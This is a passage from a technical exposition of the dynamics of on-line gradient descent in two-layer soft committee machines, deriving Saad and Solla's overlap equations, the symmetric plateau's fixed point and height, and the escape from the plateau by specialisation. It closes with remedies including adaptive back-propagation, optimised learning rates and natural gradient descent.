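For the same two-unit student, the equations give the first unit, a near-copy of teacher unit 1 with overlaps 0.9 and 0.1, rates of $dR_{11}/d\alpha\approx-0.09\,\eta$ and $dR_{12}/d\alpha\approx0.12\,\eta$. The second unit, with overlaps 0.5 and 0.5, has rates of $-0.14\,\eta$ and $0.15\,\eta$. Together the two units overlap with teacher unit 1 by 1.4 and with teacher unit 2 by 0.6, and every student unit receives the same error signal. Both units therefore move away from teacher unit 1, even though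 the first had almost matched it.

### Why no other quantity appears

The right-hand sides contain only $Q$, $R$ and $T$, so the equations are closed, meaning that we can compute how the overlaps evolve from their current values without tracking the weights. This is possible because $\delta_i$ depends on the input only through the $K+M$ activations, and the overlaps determine the joint distribution of those activations.

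The derivation requires a fresh example at each step, because the weights would already depend on a reused example and the activations would no longer have covariances $Q$ and $R$. It also requires input components that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, since otherwise dot products weighted by the input covariance would appear in the equations.

The activation function does not have to be erf, because the averages depend only on the overlaps for any smooth activation function. Older methods followed the probability distribution of all the weights and, according to *The role of biases in on-line learning of two-layer networks* (West and Saad, 1998), usually needed approximations such as a small learning rate. Closed equations for the overlaps avoid this restriction.

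### The one-unit equations

With $K=M=1$ and $T=1$ only two overlaps change. The equation for $R$ needs two values of $I_3$. In the teacher's term, $u$ is the student's activation and $v$ and $w$ are both the teacher's, so $C_{11}=Q$, $C_{12}=C_{13}=R$ and $C_{23}=C_{33}=1$. In the student's term, $w$ is the student's own activation, so $C_{13}=C_{33}=Q$ and $C_{23}=R$. The result is

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha}=\frac{2\eta}{\pi}\,\frac{1}{1+Q}\left[\frac{1+Q-R^2}{\sqrt{2(1+Q)-R^2}}-\frac{R}{\sqrt{1+2Q}}\right].$$

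The equation for $Q$ includes the $\eta^2$ term:

$$\begin{aligned}\frac{dQ}{d\alpha}=\;&\frac{4\eta}{\pi}\,\frac{1}{1+Q}\left[\frac{R}{\sqrt{2(1+Q)-R^2}}-\frac{Q}{\sqrt{1+2Q}}\right]\\&+\frac{4\eta^2}{\pi^2}\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2Q}}\left[\arcsin\frac{1+2Q-2R^2}{2(1+2Q-R^2)}-2\arcsin\frac{R}{\sqrt{2(1+3Q)(1+2Q-R^2)}}+\arcsin\frac{Q}{1+3Q}\right].\end{aligned}$$

At $Q=R=1$ the bracket in the first equation is $1/\sqrt3-1/\sqrt3=0$. The second equation's first bracket vanishes in the same way, and its three arcsines all equal $\arcsin\frac14$ and cancel. Here the student matches the teacher and makes no error on any example, so no training step changes it at any learning rate.

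A student with zero weights starts with $dR/d\alpha\approx0.45\,\eta$ and $dQ/d\alpha\approx0.21\,\eta^2$. If $\eta$ is small, the second rate is negligible and the student's vector grows in the direction of the teacher's, so $Q=R^2$. The equation for $R$ then gives the time needed to reach any overlap as an ordinary integral.

| Overlap $R$ | Time $\eta\alpha$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
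| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.026 |
| 0.8 | 6.6 | 0.0030 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.0007 |

With $\eta=0.1$ and $N=784$, reaching $R=0.9$ takes $\alpha\approx111$, or about 87,000 examples. Late in training, $1-R$ shrinks exponentially at a rate of about $0.12\,\eta$. There is no plateau, because the single student unit does not have to specialize to one of several teacher units.

### Integrating the general system

For larger networks a computer has to step the equations forward. The recipe is short:

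1. Choose $\eta$ and $T$, and set starting values for the $KM$ entries of $R$ and the $K(K+1)/2$ distinct entries of $Q$.
2. Assemble the covariance matrix $C$ from $Q$, $R$ and $T$.
3. For each $I_3$ and $I_4$ in the sums, pick out the matching $3\times3$ or $4\times4$ part of $C$ and evaluate the formula.
4. Advance all the overlaps by a small time step, and go back to step 2.
5. Insert the overlaps into the arcsine formula to get the loss at any time.

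A step of $d\alpha=1/N$ reproduces the average effect of one example in a network with $N$ inputs, but the solution is smooth enough that much longer steps usually suffice. The amount of computation does not depend on $N$.

The amount of computation grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of hidden units. Three student units and three teacher units need 15 variables, and each step needs 108 values of $I_3$ and 126 of $I_4$. With twelve units on each side, there are 222 variables and about 23,000 values of $I_4$, which a computer can still handle easily. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) integrates the equations for erf networks of this size to find where learning comes to rest, using a version of training that keeps the length of each student vector fixed. The method becomes impractical when the number of hidden units is comparable to the input dimension.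 *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* treats that case by following the distribution of the overlaps instead of each one.

The starting overlaps must differ between student units, or the units will stay identical. To predict a particular simulation, the overlaps should also start at the size its random initial weights produce, about $1/\sqrt N$. Saad and Solla used much smaller values, which lengthen the plateau.

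### Checks against networks of finite size

The equations are exact only for infinite $N$, so their practical use depends on how large $N$ must be for them to be accurate. West and Saad trained students with two hidden units on a two-unit teacher, with $N$ between 10 and 500, and compared average trajectories with the theory. Even at $N=10$ the theory matched the general course of learning, although the simulated networks consistently learned a little earlier than predicted. At $N=100$ the deviations were very small, and at 200 and 500 the loss was virtually indistinguishable from the prediction. Both the deviation of the average and the variance between runs shrank as $1/N$. West and Saad had to renumber the student units before averaging, because in small networks chance sometimes changes which student unit pairs with which teacher unit.

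This was a fairly lenient test, because the networks had adjustable biases (constants that shift each hidden unit's activation) and the teacher's two biases differed, which almost eliminates the plateau. Small random deviations have the largest effect on a plateau, because the instability that ends it also amplifies them. Barber, Saad and Sollich (1996), in *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks*, calculated the size of this effect for small learning rates and a two-unit student learning from a one-unit teacher. When the student units started out clearly different, $N>25\,\eta$ was enough to keep the correction to the loss below 10%. When every initial overlap except one squared length was zero, the requirement rose to $N>50{,}000\,\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, that means about three inputs in the first case and 5,000 in the second. The fluctuations peaked when specialisation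 set in, and the correction diverged as the initial conditions approached perfect symmetry.

Simulations with a plateau can still match the equations well at moderate $N$. Goldt and colleagues compared the loss predicted by the equations with the loss from a single run of SGD, using $N=784$, a four-unit teacher, $\eta=0.2$ and students of several sizes. The two agreed very well through the plateau and the drop that follows. A single run tests self-averaging more directly than an average over many runs, which could hide large differences between them. An input dimension of 784 is enough here, probably because random weights start with overlaps of about 0.04, much further from symmetry than in Barber and colleagues' difficult case.

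Inoue and colleagues tested teachers whose two weight vectors were not perpendicular. They simplified the equations by assuming that the two student units mirror each other at the start, but simulations with $N=1{,}000$ and fully random starts still followed the predicted curves. More recent extensions of the equations also agree with simulations. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) reports excellent agreement at moderate $N$, and Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026) found in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* that simulations with $N=784$ matched their equations for networks with a second output.

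### In what sense this is a solution

The equations are exact for infinite $N$, and their right-hand sides consist of elementary functions. Saad and Solla called their result an analytic solution and described it as exact in the title of their letter. But no formula gives the loss as a function of $\alpha$ for a general network, and the learning curves in their papers come from numerical integration.

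Closed-form results exist mainly at fixed points, where all the derivatives vanish, and close to them, where linearizing the equations gives rates of growth or decay. For example, the plateau loss of 0.0203 for three units comes from a fixed point of the equations without the $\eta^2$ term. Symmetry makes such calculations manageable. When all student units play equivalent roles, the 15 overlaps of the three-unit problem reduce to four: a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit, its overlap with each of the other teacher units, its squared length, and its overlap with each of the other student units.

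Even with this reduction, there is not always a closed formula. For a student with fewer units than the teacher, Saad and Solla could only approximate the final overlaps, with an expansion in $1/K$. For students with more units than the teacher, Goldt and colleagues needed eight variables, and some of the resulting equations are too long to fit on a page.

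## Why the loss stops falling: the symmetric plateau

The plateau lies near a fixed point of Saad and Solla's equations, where every overlap stops changing even though the student is still far from matching the teacher. For small learning rates, this fixed point has a simple closed form, which gives the loss on the plateau and shows what the student has and has not learned.

### How the student gets there

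In Saad and Solla's three-unit run, the student vectors start practically perpendicular to one another and to the teacher vectors. With all these overlaps set to zero, the equation for $R$ reduces to

$$\frac{dR_{in}}{d\alpha}=\frac{2\eta}{\pi}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1+Q_{ii})}},$$

which lies between $0.37\,\eta$ and $0.45\,\eta$ for the initial squared lengths of 0 to 0.5. The right-hand side does not depend on $n$, so each student vector gains overlap with all three teacher vectors at the same speed. On average, the teacher's output times the input points along the sum $\mathbf B_1+\mathbf B_2+\mathbf B_3$, and a student with small overlaps receives no other signal.

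Saad and Solla find that the overlaps between different student units settle at 0.2, while the squared lengths of the student vectors stay somewhat above 0.2.

### Solving for the fixed point

Let $Q$ be the squared length of each student vector, $C$ the dot product of any two different student vectors, and $R$ the dot product of any student vector with any teacher vector. Without the $\eta^2$ term, the equations have a fixed point at which $Q=C$. Two vectors of squared length $Q$ whose dot product is also $Q$ must be equal, so all student units are identical at this fixed point.

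Inserting these values into the integrals $I_3$ leaves two equations:

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha}=\frac{2\eta}{\pi}\frac{1}{1+Q}\left[\frac{1+Q-MR^2}{\sqrt{2(1+Q)-R^2}}-\frac{KR}{\sqrt{1+2Q}}\right],$$

$$\frac{dQ}{d\alpha}=\frac{4\eta}{\pi}\frac{1}{1+Q}\left[\frac{MR}{\sqrt{2(1+Q)-R^2}}-\frac{KQ}{\sqrt{1+2Q}}\right].$$

For $K=M=1$ they are the one-unit equations without the $\eta^2$ term. At a fixed point both brackets vanish. Dividing one condition by the other removes the square roots:

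$$\frac{1+Q-MR^2}{MR}=\frac RQ\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q(1+Q)=MR^2(1+Q)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q=MR^2 .$$

Putting $R^2=Q/M$ back into the second condition, with $K=M$, gives $(2K-1)Q^2+(2K-2)Q-1=0$. The left-hand side factorises into $\big((2K-1)Q-1\big)(Q+1)$, and a squared length cannot be negative, so

$$Q=C=\frac{1}{2K-1},\qquad R=\frac{1}{\sqrt{K(2K-1)}} .$$

For three units, $Q=C=0.2$ and $R=0.258$.

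The relation $Q=MR^2$ implies that every student vector equals $R\,(\mathbf B_1+\dots+\mathbf B_M)$. A vector with overlap $R$ with each of $M$ perpendicular unit vectors has a squared length of at least $MR^2$, and exactly $MR^2$ only if it has no component in any other direction. The student vectors lie in the space that the teacher vectors span, but they all point along the sum of the teacher vectors instead of matching individual ones. With three units, each student vector has length 0.447 and makes an angle of 55° with every teacher vector.

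### The height of the plateau

At the fixed point the loss formula becomes very simple. The argument of every student–student arcsine is $Q/(1+Q)=1/(2K)$, and the argument of every student–teacher arcsine, $R/\sqrt{2(1+Q)}$, is also $1/(2K)$. There are $K^2$ student–student terms with a plus sign and $K^2$ student–teacher terms counted twice with a minus sign, and the teacher contributes $K\pi/6$. Together they give

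$$\epsilon_g^*=\frac K\pi\left\{\frac\pi6-K\arcsin\frac1{2K}\right\}.$$

For $K=3$ the argument is $1/6$ and the loss is 0.0203, about 4% of the 0.5 that a student with zero weights would have.

| Units $K=M$ | $Q=C$ | $R$ | Plateau loss | Loss per teacher unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.408 | 0.0116 | 0.0058 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.258 | 0.0203 | 0.0068 |
| 4 | 0.143 | 0.189 | 0.0284 | 0.0071 |
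| 10 | 0.053 | 0.073 | 0.0745 | 0.0074 |
| Very large | → 0 | → 0 | grows with $K$ | 0.0075 |

### Why identical units can do no better

A student whose units all point along the sum of the teacher vectors can respond only to $s=(y_1+\dots+y_K)/\sqrt K$, the teacher's activations added up and scaled to variance one. One can work out the best possible answer for someone who knows $s$ and nothing else. Given $s$, each $y_n$ equals $s/\sqrt K$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $1-1/K$. An erf unit behaves on average like a threshold unit with standard normal noise, so the extra noise only rescales its argument:

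$$\mathbb E[g(y_n)\,|\,s]=g\!\left(\frac{s/\sqrt K}{\sqrt{1+1-1/K}}\right)=g\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2K-1}}\right).$$

Given $s$, the best guess for the teacher's output is $K$ times the expected output of one teacher unit. At the fixed point each student unit has activation $R\sqrt K\,s=s/\sqrt{2K-1}$, so the student's output equals this best guess. No function of $s$ has a lower loss.

The remaining error comes from inputs whose activations have the same sum but are distributed differently among the teacher units. With three teacher units, the teacher's output is 2.05 for an input with activations $(1,1,1)$. For activations $(3,0,0)$, the sum is the same, but the first unit saturates and the teacher's output is 1.00. The plateau student's output is 1.68 in both cases. The student can give different outputs for such inputs only if its units become different from each other.

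This also explains why training stalls. The student's average error is zero at every value of $s$, so on average the examples don't move the student's weights along the sum direction. They don't move the weights in any other direction either, because the three teacher units are interchangeable as long as the student units are identical. In practice the student units are never exactly identical, so the plateau eventually ends.

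### What the student has learned

The Hermite expansion says more precisely which part of the teacher the student has captured. It writes an activation function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another when the input is a standard normal variable. The first few are $x$, $x^2-1$ and $x^3-3x$. Because erf is an odd function, only the odd ones appear:

$$g(x)\approx0.564\,x-0.047\,(x^3-3x)+\dots$$

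The linear coefficient is $1/\sqrt\pi$. This is smaller than the slope of 0.8 at zero because it is the slope of the best straight-line fit over the whole range of inputs, including the flat ends of the curve. For a weight vector of length one, the unit's total variance is $1/3$, and the variances of the parts add up to this total because the parts are uncorrelated. The linear part has variance $1/\pi$, so it accounts for a fraction $3/\pi$ of the total, or 95.5%. The cubic part accounts for 4.0% and the higher-order parts for the remaining 0.5%.

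One can read the same numbers off the arcsine identity. For vectors of length one with overlap $\rho$, the average product of two units' outputs is

$$\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac\rho2=\frac{\rho}{\pi}+\frac{\rho^3}{24\pi}+\dots,$$

with the linear part's variance in front of $\rho$ and the cubic part's in front of $\rho^3$. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* uses this structure to split the whole loss by order. In Saad and Solla's notation, and for weight vectors of length one, the part of order $\ell$ is proportional to

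$$\sum_{i,k}Q_{ik}^{\,\ell}+\sum_{n,m}T_{nm}^{\,\ell}-2\sum_{i,n}R_{in}^{\,\ell}.$$

For $\ell=1$ this is the squared distance between the sum of the student vectors and the sum of the teacher vectors. A student can make it zero without resembling any individual teacher unit. For $\ell=3$ the overlaps are cubed, so many weak overlaps contribute little. The cubes of nine overlaps of 0.258 add up to 0.15, while a perfect student has three overlaps of 1, whose cubes add up to 3.

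At the plateau the student has learned the linear part of the teacher exactly. The linear part of the teacher's output is $\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\sum_n y_n$. The student's vectors are shorter than one, which makes the slope of its units' best straight line steeper, namely $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sqrt{1+Q}$. With $K$ units, each with activation $R\sum_ny_n$, the student's linear part is

$$K\cdot\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+Q}}\cdot R\sum_n y_n=\frac1{\sqrt\pi}\sum_ny_n$$

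for every $K$. The plateau loss therefore consists entirely of nonlinear parts. A student that learned the linear part and nothing more would have a loss of

$$\frac12\left(\frac13-\frac1\pi\right)=\frac{\pi-3}{6\pi}\approx0.0075$$

per teacher unit, which is the large-$K$ limit in the table. For three units that makes 0.0225, compared with the 0.0203 of the actual plateau. The student gains the small difference because its units are curved too, and because $1/K^2$ of the variance of the teacher's cubic part depends on $s$ alone. In a network with ten hidden units that fraction is 1%, and the plateau student is hardly better than linear regression.

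The expansion also explains why the plateau is so low relative to the starting loss. An erf teacher with unit-length vectors is nearly linear, and the student quickly learns the linear part, which accounts for 95% of the teacher's output variance. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* finds the same order of events in networks whose width grows with the input dimension. Before specialisation, those students learn only the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher, and erf has no quadratic part.

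### Students with more or fewer units than the teacher

Saad and Solla also solve the fixed-point conditions for $K\neq M$. As before, $C=Q$ and $R=\sqrt{Q/M}$, and $Q$ is now the positive solution of

$$K^2(2M-1)\,Q^2+2M(K^2-M)\,Q-M^2=0 .$$

The student vectors again point along the sum of the teacher vectors, but the student's output, $K\,g(\sqrt Q\,s)$, is no longer the best function of $s$, which is $M\,g(s/\sqrt{2M-1})$. The two functions cannot be equal if $K$ and $M$ differ.

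Extra student units can therefore raise the plateau. On a two-unit teacher, a two-unit student stalls at a loss of 0.0116 and a four-unit student at 0.0136. With more units, each one has a shorter weight vector and stays closer to the linear part of the erf, so the student captures less of the teacher's nonlinearity. A student with too few units can be too nonlinear. Two units learning from a three-unit teacher need long weight vectors to produce enough output, and they plateau at 0.0235, slightly above the loss of the best linear function.

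This difference disappears if one rescales the student's output by $M/K$. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021) use this normalisation in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*. In their equations the overlaps at the fixed point depend only on $M$, so the plateau height is the same for every student size. They also divide the outputs so that the loss does not grow with the number of teacher units. Their plateau height converges to 0.0075 as $M$ grows, which is the loss per unit in the last row of the table.

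### How the learning rate changes the height

The fixed point describes the limit of vanishing learning rate, in which the plateau's height does not depend on $\eta$. At a finite learning rate, a larger $\eta$ gives a slightly higher plateau. Saad and Solla state the opposite in both 1995 papers, the conference paper and *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, but their formula in the conference paper gives the correct direction.

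Their explanation starts from the squared lengths, which stay above the overlaps between units. They write the student vectors as

$$\mathbf J_i=R\sum_n\mathbf B_n+\mathbf J_i^\perp,\qquad \Delta=|\mathbf J_i^\perp|^2,$$

where $\mathbf J_i^\perp$ is perpendicular to all teacher vectors and adds only error. The excess $\Delta$ grows with $\eta$, because larger steps add more length in irrelevant directions. Assuming that the perpendicular parts of different units are uncorrelated, they obtain

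$$\epsilon_g\approx\epsilon_g^*+\frac K\pi\sqrt{\frac{2K-1}{2K+1}}\;\Delta .$$

For three units, the factor in front of $\Delta$ is 0.81, so an excess of 0.04 would raise the loss from 0.020 to about 0.052.

The assumption of uncorrelated parts makes this estimate too large. The perpendicular parts affect the output mainly through their sum, because the student adds up its units and each unit is nearly linear. If three perpendicular parts of squared length 0.04 cancel in the sum, the exact loss formula gives 0.0206, barely above the fixed point. Gradient descent pushes the student towards this cancellation: for small deviations, it shrinks the sum at a rate of about $1.6\,\eta$ and, to the same order, leaves the parts that cancel unchanged. Random initial vectors therefore lose their common irrelevant part quickly, but the differences between them persist much longer, as does the gap between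 $Q$ and $C$.

The common part cannot vanish completely, because every example adds to it. It settles where the squared length that the steps add, $\eta^2\,\mathbb E[\delta_i^2]$ per unit of $\alpha$, balances what gradient descent removes. The resulting increase in the loss is $\eta K\,\mathbb E[\delta_i^2]/4$ to first order in $\eta$. On the three-unit plateau $\mathbb E[\delta_i^2]$ is about 0.0195, so the height is roughly

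$$0.0203+0.0146\,\eta .$$

At $\eta=0.1$ that is 0.0218, or 7% above the small-$\eta$ value.

West (1997), in *The Role of Biases in Neural Network Models*, followed the fixed point numerically to larger learning rates, for five units. As $\eta$ increased, $R$ hardly changed, while $Q$ rose and $C$ fell, until the overlaps diverged at a critical learning rate. West also found that the student does not stay at a point with $Q=C$ when $\eta$ is finite, because the $\eta^2$ term makes differences between the student units in irrelevant directions grow at a rate proportional to $\eta^2$. The student moves to a second fixed point with $Q>C$. These differences do not help it specialise, because every student unit still has the same overlap with every teacher unit.

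The trend is the same with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. In *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks*, Citton, Richert and Biehl (2025) integrated the full equations for a two-unit ReLU student. Its plateau was shorter and higher at larger learning rates, which they describe as similar to the behaviour of networks with S-shaped activation functions.

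## How hidden units specialise and the plateau ends

All overlaps are constant at the symmetric fixed point, but the point is a saddle. A student that starts slightly away from it returns quickly in some directions and drifts away slowly in others. We can identify these directions by linearising the equations, which means keeping only the terms proportional to a small displacement from the fixed point.

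### The direction that grows

Suppose that every student–teacher overlap differs slightly from its fixed-point value, $R_{in}=R+\rho_{in}$, and that the small numbers $\rho_{in}$ add up to zero along each row and each column of the matrix. Zero row sums mean that no student vector moves along the sum of the teacher vectors. Zero column sums mean that the student units, taken together, gain no overlap with any teacher unit. With these conditions the student–student overlaps do not change to first order. In the equation for $R_{in}$ without the $\eta^2$ term, nearly everything proportional to $\rho_{in}$ cancels because of the fixed-point conditions. One term survives:

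$$\frac{d\rho_{in}}{d\alpha}=\frac{2\eta}{\pi}\,\frac{R}{\big(2(1+Q)-R^2\big)^{3/2}}\;\rho_{in}=\frac{\eta}{\tau}\,\rho_{in}.$$

At the fixed point $2(1+Q)-R^2=(2K+1)/K$, which gives the time constant of Saad and Solla:

$$\tau=\frac{\pi}{2K}\,(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2}.$$

It is 15.2 for two units, 21.7 for three, and close to $2\pi K$ for many.

The surviving term comes from the average $\mathbb E[g'(x_i)g'(y_n)]$, which is large when a student unit and a teacher unit tend to be in the steep part of their curves on the same inputs. The student unit learns most about the teacher unit from these inputs, and a slightly larger overlap makes them slightly more common, which increases the overlap further. By Price's theorem the growth rate equals $\eta\,\mathbb E[g''(x_i)g''(y_n)]$, so the units specialise only because the activation function is curved. The rate would be zero for linear units,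 whose slope is constant.

Saad and Solla number the student units so that unit $i$ specialises on teacher unit $i$. Its overlap with teacher unit $i$ rises by $r$, and its overlap with each other teacher unit falls by $r/(K-1)$. With $K=3$ and $r=0.1$, a student vector's overlaps change from 0.258 with each teacher vector to 0.358, 0.208 and 0.208, and its angle to the matching teacher vector shrinks from 55° to 39°.

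Any set of $\rho_{in}$ with zero row and column sums grows at the same rate as this pattern, and with three units there are four independent sets. The random differences at the start therefore keep their proportions while they grow, and they determine which student unit ends up with which teacher unit. If instead all student units move towards the same teacher unit, the column sums are no longer zero and the displacement decays, at a rate of about $1.6\,\eta$ for three units. This shift would introduce an error in the linear part of the student's output, which is exactly right on the plateau.

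### Why the loss stays flat

In the loss formula, all the student–teacher arcsines have the same slope at the fixed point. Since the $\rho_{in}$ add up to zero, their first-order effects on the loss cancel. The first change is quadratic,

$$\epsilon_g-\epsilon_g^*=-\frac{1}{2\tau}\sum_{i,n}\rho_{in}^2,$$

which for three units is $-0.104\,r^2$. When $r$ reaches 0.01, the loss has fallen by about 0.00001 from its plateau value of 0.0203. Even at $r=0.1$ it has fallen by only 5%, although each student unit now clearly prefers one teacher unit. Someone who watched only the loss would miss most of the process.

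The student–student overlaps also change late, since their changes are of order $r^2$ too. With three units, the squared lengths rise by $1.5\,r^2$ and the overlaps between different student units fall by $0.75\,r^2$. This matches Saad and Solla's run, where the student–teacher overlaps split first and the student–student overlaps split later.

West and Saad (1997), in *On-line learning with adaptive back-propagation in two-layer networks*, calculated all four growth rates of the reduced problem in which the student units play equivalent roles. For three units, in the notation used here, they are $+0.046\,\eta$, $0$, $-1.15\,\eta$ and $-3.23\,\eta$. The zero rate belongs to the long-lived differences between the student vectors in irrelevant directions. The slower decaying mode decays 25 times as fast as the growing mode grows, and for $K$ units the ratio is $(2K-1)^2$. The student therefore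 gets near the fixed point much faster than it moves away.

### How long the plateau lasts

A difference that starts at $r_0$ grows as $r_0\,e^{\eta\alpha/\tau}$, so it reaches a size $r_1$ after

$$\alpha=\frac{\tau}{\eta}\,\ln\frac{r_1}{r_0}.$$

The plateau's length is proportional to $1/\eta$ and to the logarithm of the inverse of the initial difference between hidden units. Saad and Solla compared runs at several learning rates and found that the plateau was shorter at higher rates, consistent with the $1/\eta$ scaling.

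In Saad and Solla's three-unit run at $\eta=0.1$, a small difference between hidden units takes $\alpha\approx217$ to grow by a factor of $e$. The initial overlaps are at most $10^{-12}$, and growth from there to 0.1 takes about 25 such periods, or $\alpha\approx5{,}500$. Networks of realistic size start much further from symmetry, so their plateaus are shorter.

| Inputs $N$ | Typical initial overlap $1/\sqrt N$ | Factors of $e$ up to 0.1 | Time $\alpha$ at $\eta=0.1$ |
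|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | $10^{-12}$ | 25.3 | 5,500 |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 11.5 | 2,500 |
| $10^{6}$ | $10^{-3}$ | 4.6 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 250 |

With 1,000 inputs the plateau is about 22 times shorter than in the 1995 run. This figure is rough, because halving the initial difference adds about 150 to $\alpha$, and the true difference depends on the lengths of the initial vectors and on chance. The plateau's length grows logarithmically with $N$ only when measured in $\alpha$. The number of training examples is $\alpha N$, so a student with a million inputs needs about a billion examples to leave the plateau, compared with 250,000 for a student with a thousand.

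Biehl, Riegler and Wöhler analysed these transients more closely in 1996 and confirmed the logarithmic dependence on the initial conditions. They also found that the equations have further fixed points, so a run can pass through several plateaus with successively lower losses. In *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Rattray and Saad considered it unclear whether random starts often lead to those other points. When they integrated the equations from random starts with up to ten hidden units, the results agreed well with the symmetric description, which has only one plateau.

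### Larger networks and larger learning rates

At a fixed learning rate the escape time grows in proportion to $K$, but larger networks cannot use the same learning rate. West and Saad computed the growth rate numerically beyond the small-$\eta$ regime and found that it rises with $\eta$ to a maximum and then falls. At still larger learning rates, depending on $K$ and the length of the teacher's vectors, either the student vectors grow without limit or the growth rate turns negative. In that case the plateau becomes stable and the student never specialises.

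The best learning rate on the plateau shrinks as $K^{-5/3}$, and even at that rate the escape time grows as $K^{8/3}$. A network with ten times as many hidden units therefore stays on the plateau about 460 times longer. West and Saad attribute this to the similarity of the student units, whose errors add up instead of partly cancelling. Each large step also lengthens the weight vectors in irrelevant directions. Once the units have specialised, the remaining time grows only in proportion to $K$ in almost all the cases they studied, so the plateau takes up most of the training time in large networks.

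Short teacher vectors also slow the escape from the plateau. With three units, reducing the squared length of the teacher vectors from 1 to 0.1 raises the time constant from 21.7 to about 590. The teacher units then operate almost entirely in the linear part of their curves, so the student has little information to tell them apart. For very short vectors, the escape time grows as the inverse fourth power of their length.

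### Teachers with unequal units

With an isotropic teacher, all student units specialise at the same time, because every suitable pattern of differences among them grows at the same rate. For graded teachers, Saad and Solla found one-by-one learning, which is a sequence of separate escapes from the plateau, starting with the strongest teacher unit.

The strength of the nonlinear signal explains the order of specialisation. The output of a teacher unit with squared length $T$ has variance $\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{T}{1+T}$, of which the linear part contributes $\frac2\pi\frac{T}{1+T}$. The nonlinear part contributes the rest, which is 0.015 for $T=1$ and 0.040 for $T=2$. Doubling $T$ from 1 to 2 thus makes the variance that drives specialisation 2.7 times as large.

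A graded teacher also removes the dependence on tiny initial overlaps. If all student–teacher overlaps start at exactly zero, an isotropic teacher gives a student unit no reason to prefer one teacher unit to another, and the student stays on the plateau forever. With unequal teacher units the preferences arise by themselves. A student unit of squared length $Q$ that starts with zero overlaps gains overlap with teacher unit $n$ at the rate

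$$\frac{2\eta}{\pi}\,\frac{T_{nn}}{\sqrt{(1+Q)(1+T_{nn})}},$$

which is 63% higher for $T_{nn}=2$ than for $T_{nn}=1$. Saad, in *The Theory of On-Line Learning*, shows such a run, with two teacher units of squared length 1 and 2 and three student units whose initial squared lengths differ. All the other overlaps that change start at exactly zero, which corresponds to infinitely many inputs. The student still leaves the symmetric stage. Two of its units each align with one teacher unit, and the third shrinks to zero.

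### Breaking the symmetry by hand

Since the hidden units are interchangeable, one remedy for the plateau is to make them different from the start. One proposal added a penalty that forces the student's hidden units into a fixed order of weight. West and Saad report that this shortened training considerably for a very simple network, but that with isotropic teachers the student stayed trapped indefinitely.

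West and Saad sped up the escape from the plateau by replacing the factor $g'(x_i)$ with $g'(\beta x_i)$. This factor is the only one that differs between the student units' updates, and on the plateau it is nearly the same for all of them. Setting $\beta>1$ narrows the curve, so small differences between activations produce larger differences between updates. The best value is $\beta=4K$ for small learning rates and teacher vectors of length one. With $K=3$ units, this gives $\beta=12$ and makes the escape about 2.9 times faster.

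The gain shrinks to a factor of $K^{1/6}$ when each method uses its best learning rate, with the escape time growing as $K^{5/2}$ instead of $K^{8/3}$. The large $\beta$ also slows learning after the plateau. In West and Saad's three-unit run, ordinary gradient descent converged faster once the units had specialised. A user would have to change $\beta$ at the right moment, and its best value depends on the length of the teacher vectors, which is unknown in practice.

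### Choosing the learning rate

One could also adjust the learning rate during training, most simply with a greedy rule that always chooses the $\eta$ that makes the loss fall fastest. Saad notes that this works in some phases of learning and is useless in others. The loss changes at a rate $-A\eta+B\eta^2$, where $A$ is the squared size of the gradient and $B$ measures the noise from single examples, so the greedy choice is $\eta=A/2B$. On the plateau the gradient almost vanishes, which makes this $\eta$ tiny. For a three-unit student that differs from the fixed point only by $r=0.01$ along the growing direction, it is about 0.00001, and growth would take ten thousand times longer than at $\eta=0.1$. The greedy rule avoids a tiny increase in the loss now but gives up the much larger decrease that specialisation would bring later.

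*Globally Optimal Parameters for On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* instead maximises the total fall in loss over a fixed stretch of training. It treats the learning rate as a function of time and imposes the equations for the overlaps as constraints, each with its own Lagrange multiplier. *Globally Optimal Learning Rates for Multilayer Neural Networks* extends the method to separate learning rates for different weight vectors. In their later comparison, Rattray and Saad found that the optimal rate on the plateau is close to the critical value above which the student vectors grow without limit. The $K^{8/3}$ law already assumes the optimal rate, so a better learning-rate schedule cannot avoid it.

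The calculation requires the teacher's overlaps, so it can serve as a benchmark for other methods but can't be used to train networks in practice. The same is true of attempts to optimise the whole update rule. In *Functional optimization of online algorithms in multilayer neural networks*, Vicente and Caticha (1997) derived the rule that lowers the loss most per example, and it greatly reduced the plateaus in simulations. Greedy optimisation works better here than when it can change only the size of the update, because it can also change how the update depends on the activations and the error. Even so, Rattray and Saad found in *Globally Optimal On-line Learning Rules* that a rule optimised over all of training can do significantly better.

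### Natural gradient descent

The most effective practical proposal of the decade was Shun-ichi Amari's natural gradient descent. It measures the size of a step by how much the network's output distribution changes, rather than by how far the weights move, as ordinary gradient descent does. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which defines this measure. For the soft committee machine, the block of the matrix that links student units $i$ and $k$ is the average of $g'(x_i)\,g'(x_k)\,\boldsymbol\xi\boldsymbol\xi^{\mathsf T}$.

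When two student units are nearly identical, moving them apart hardly changes the output, so the Fisher matrix has very small entries for such steps and its inverse magnifies these steps. For three student units with squared lengths 0.24 and mutual overlaps of 0.2, in input directions perpendicular to the student vectors, the inverse magnifies a step that separates the units about 500 times more than one that moves them together. Ordinary gradient descent takes these separating steps too slowly on the plateau.

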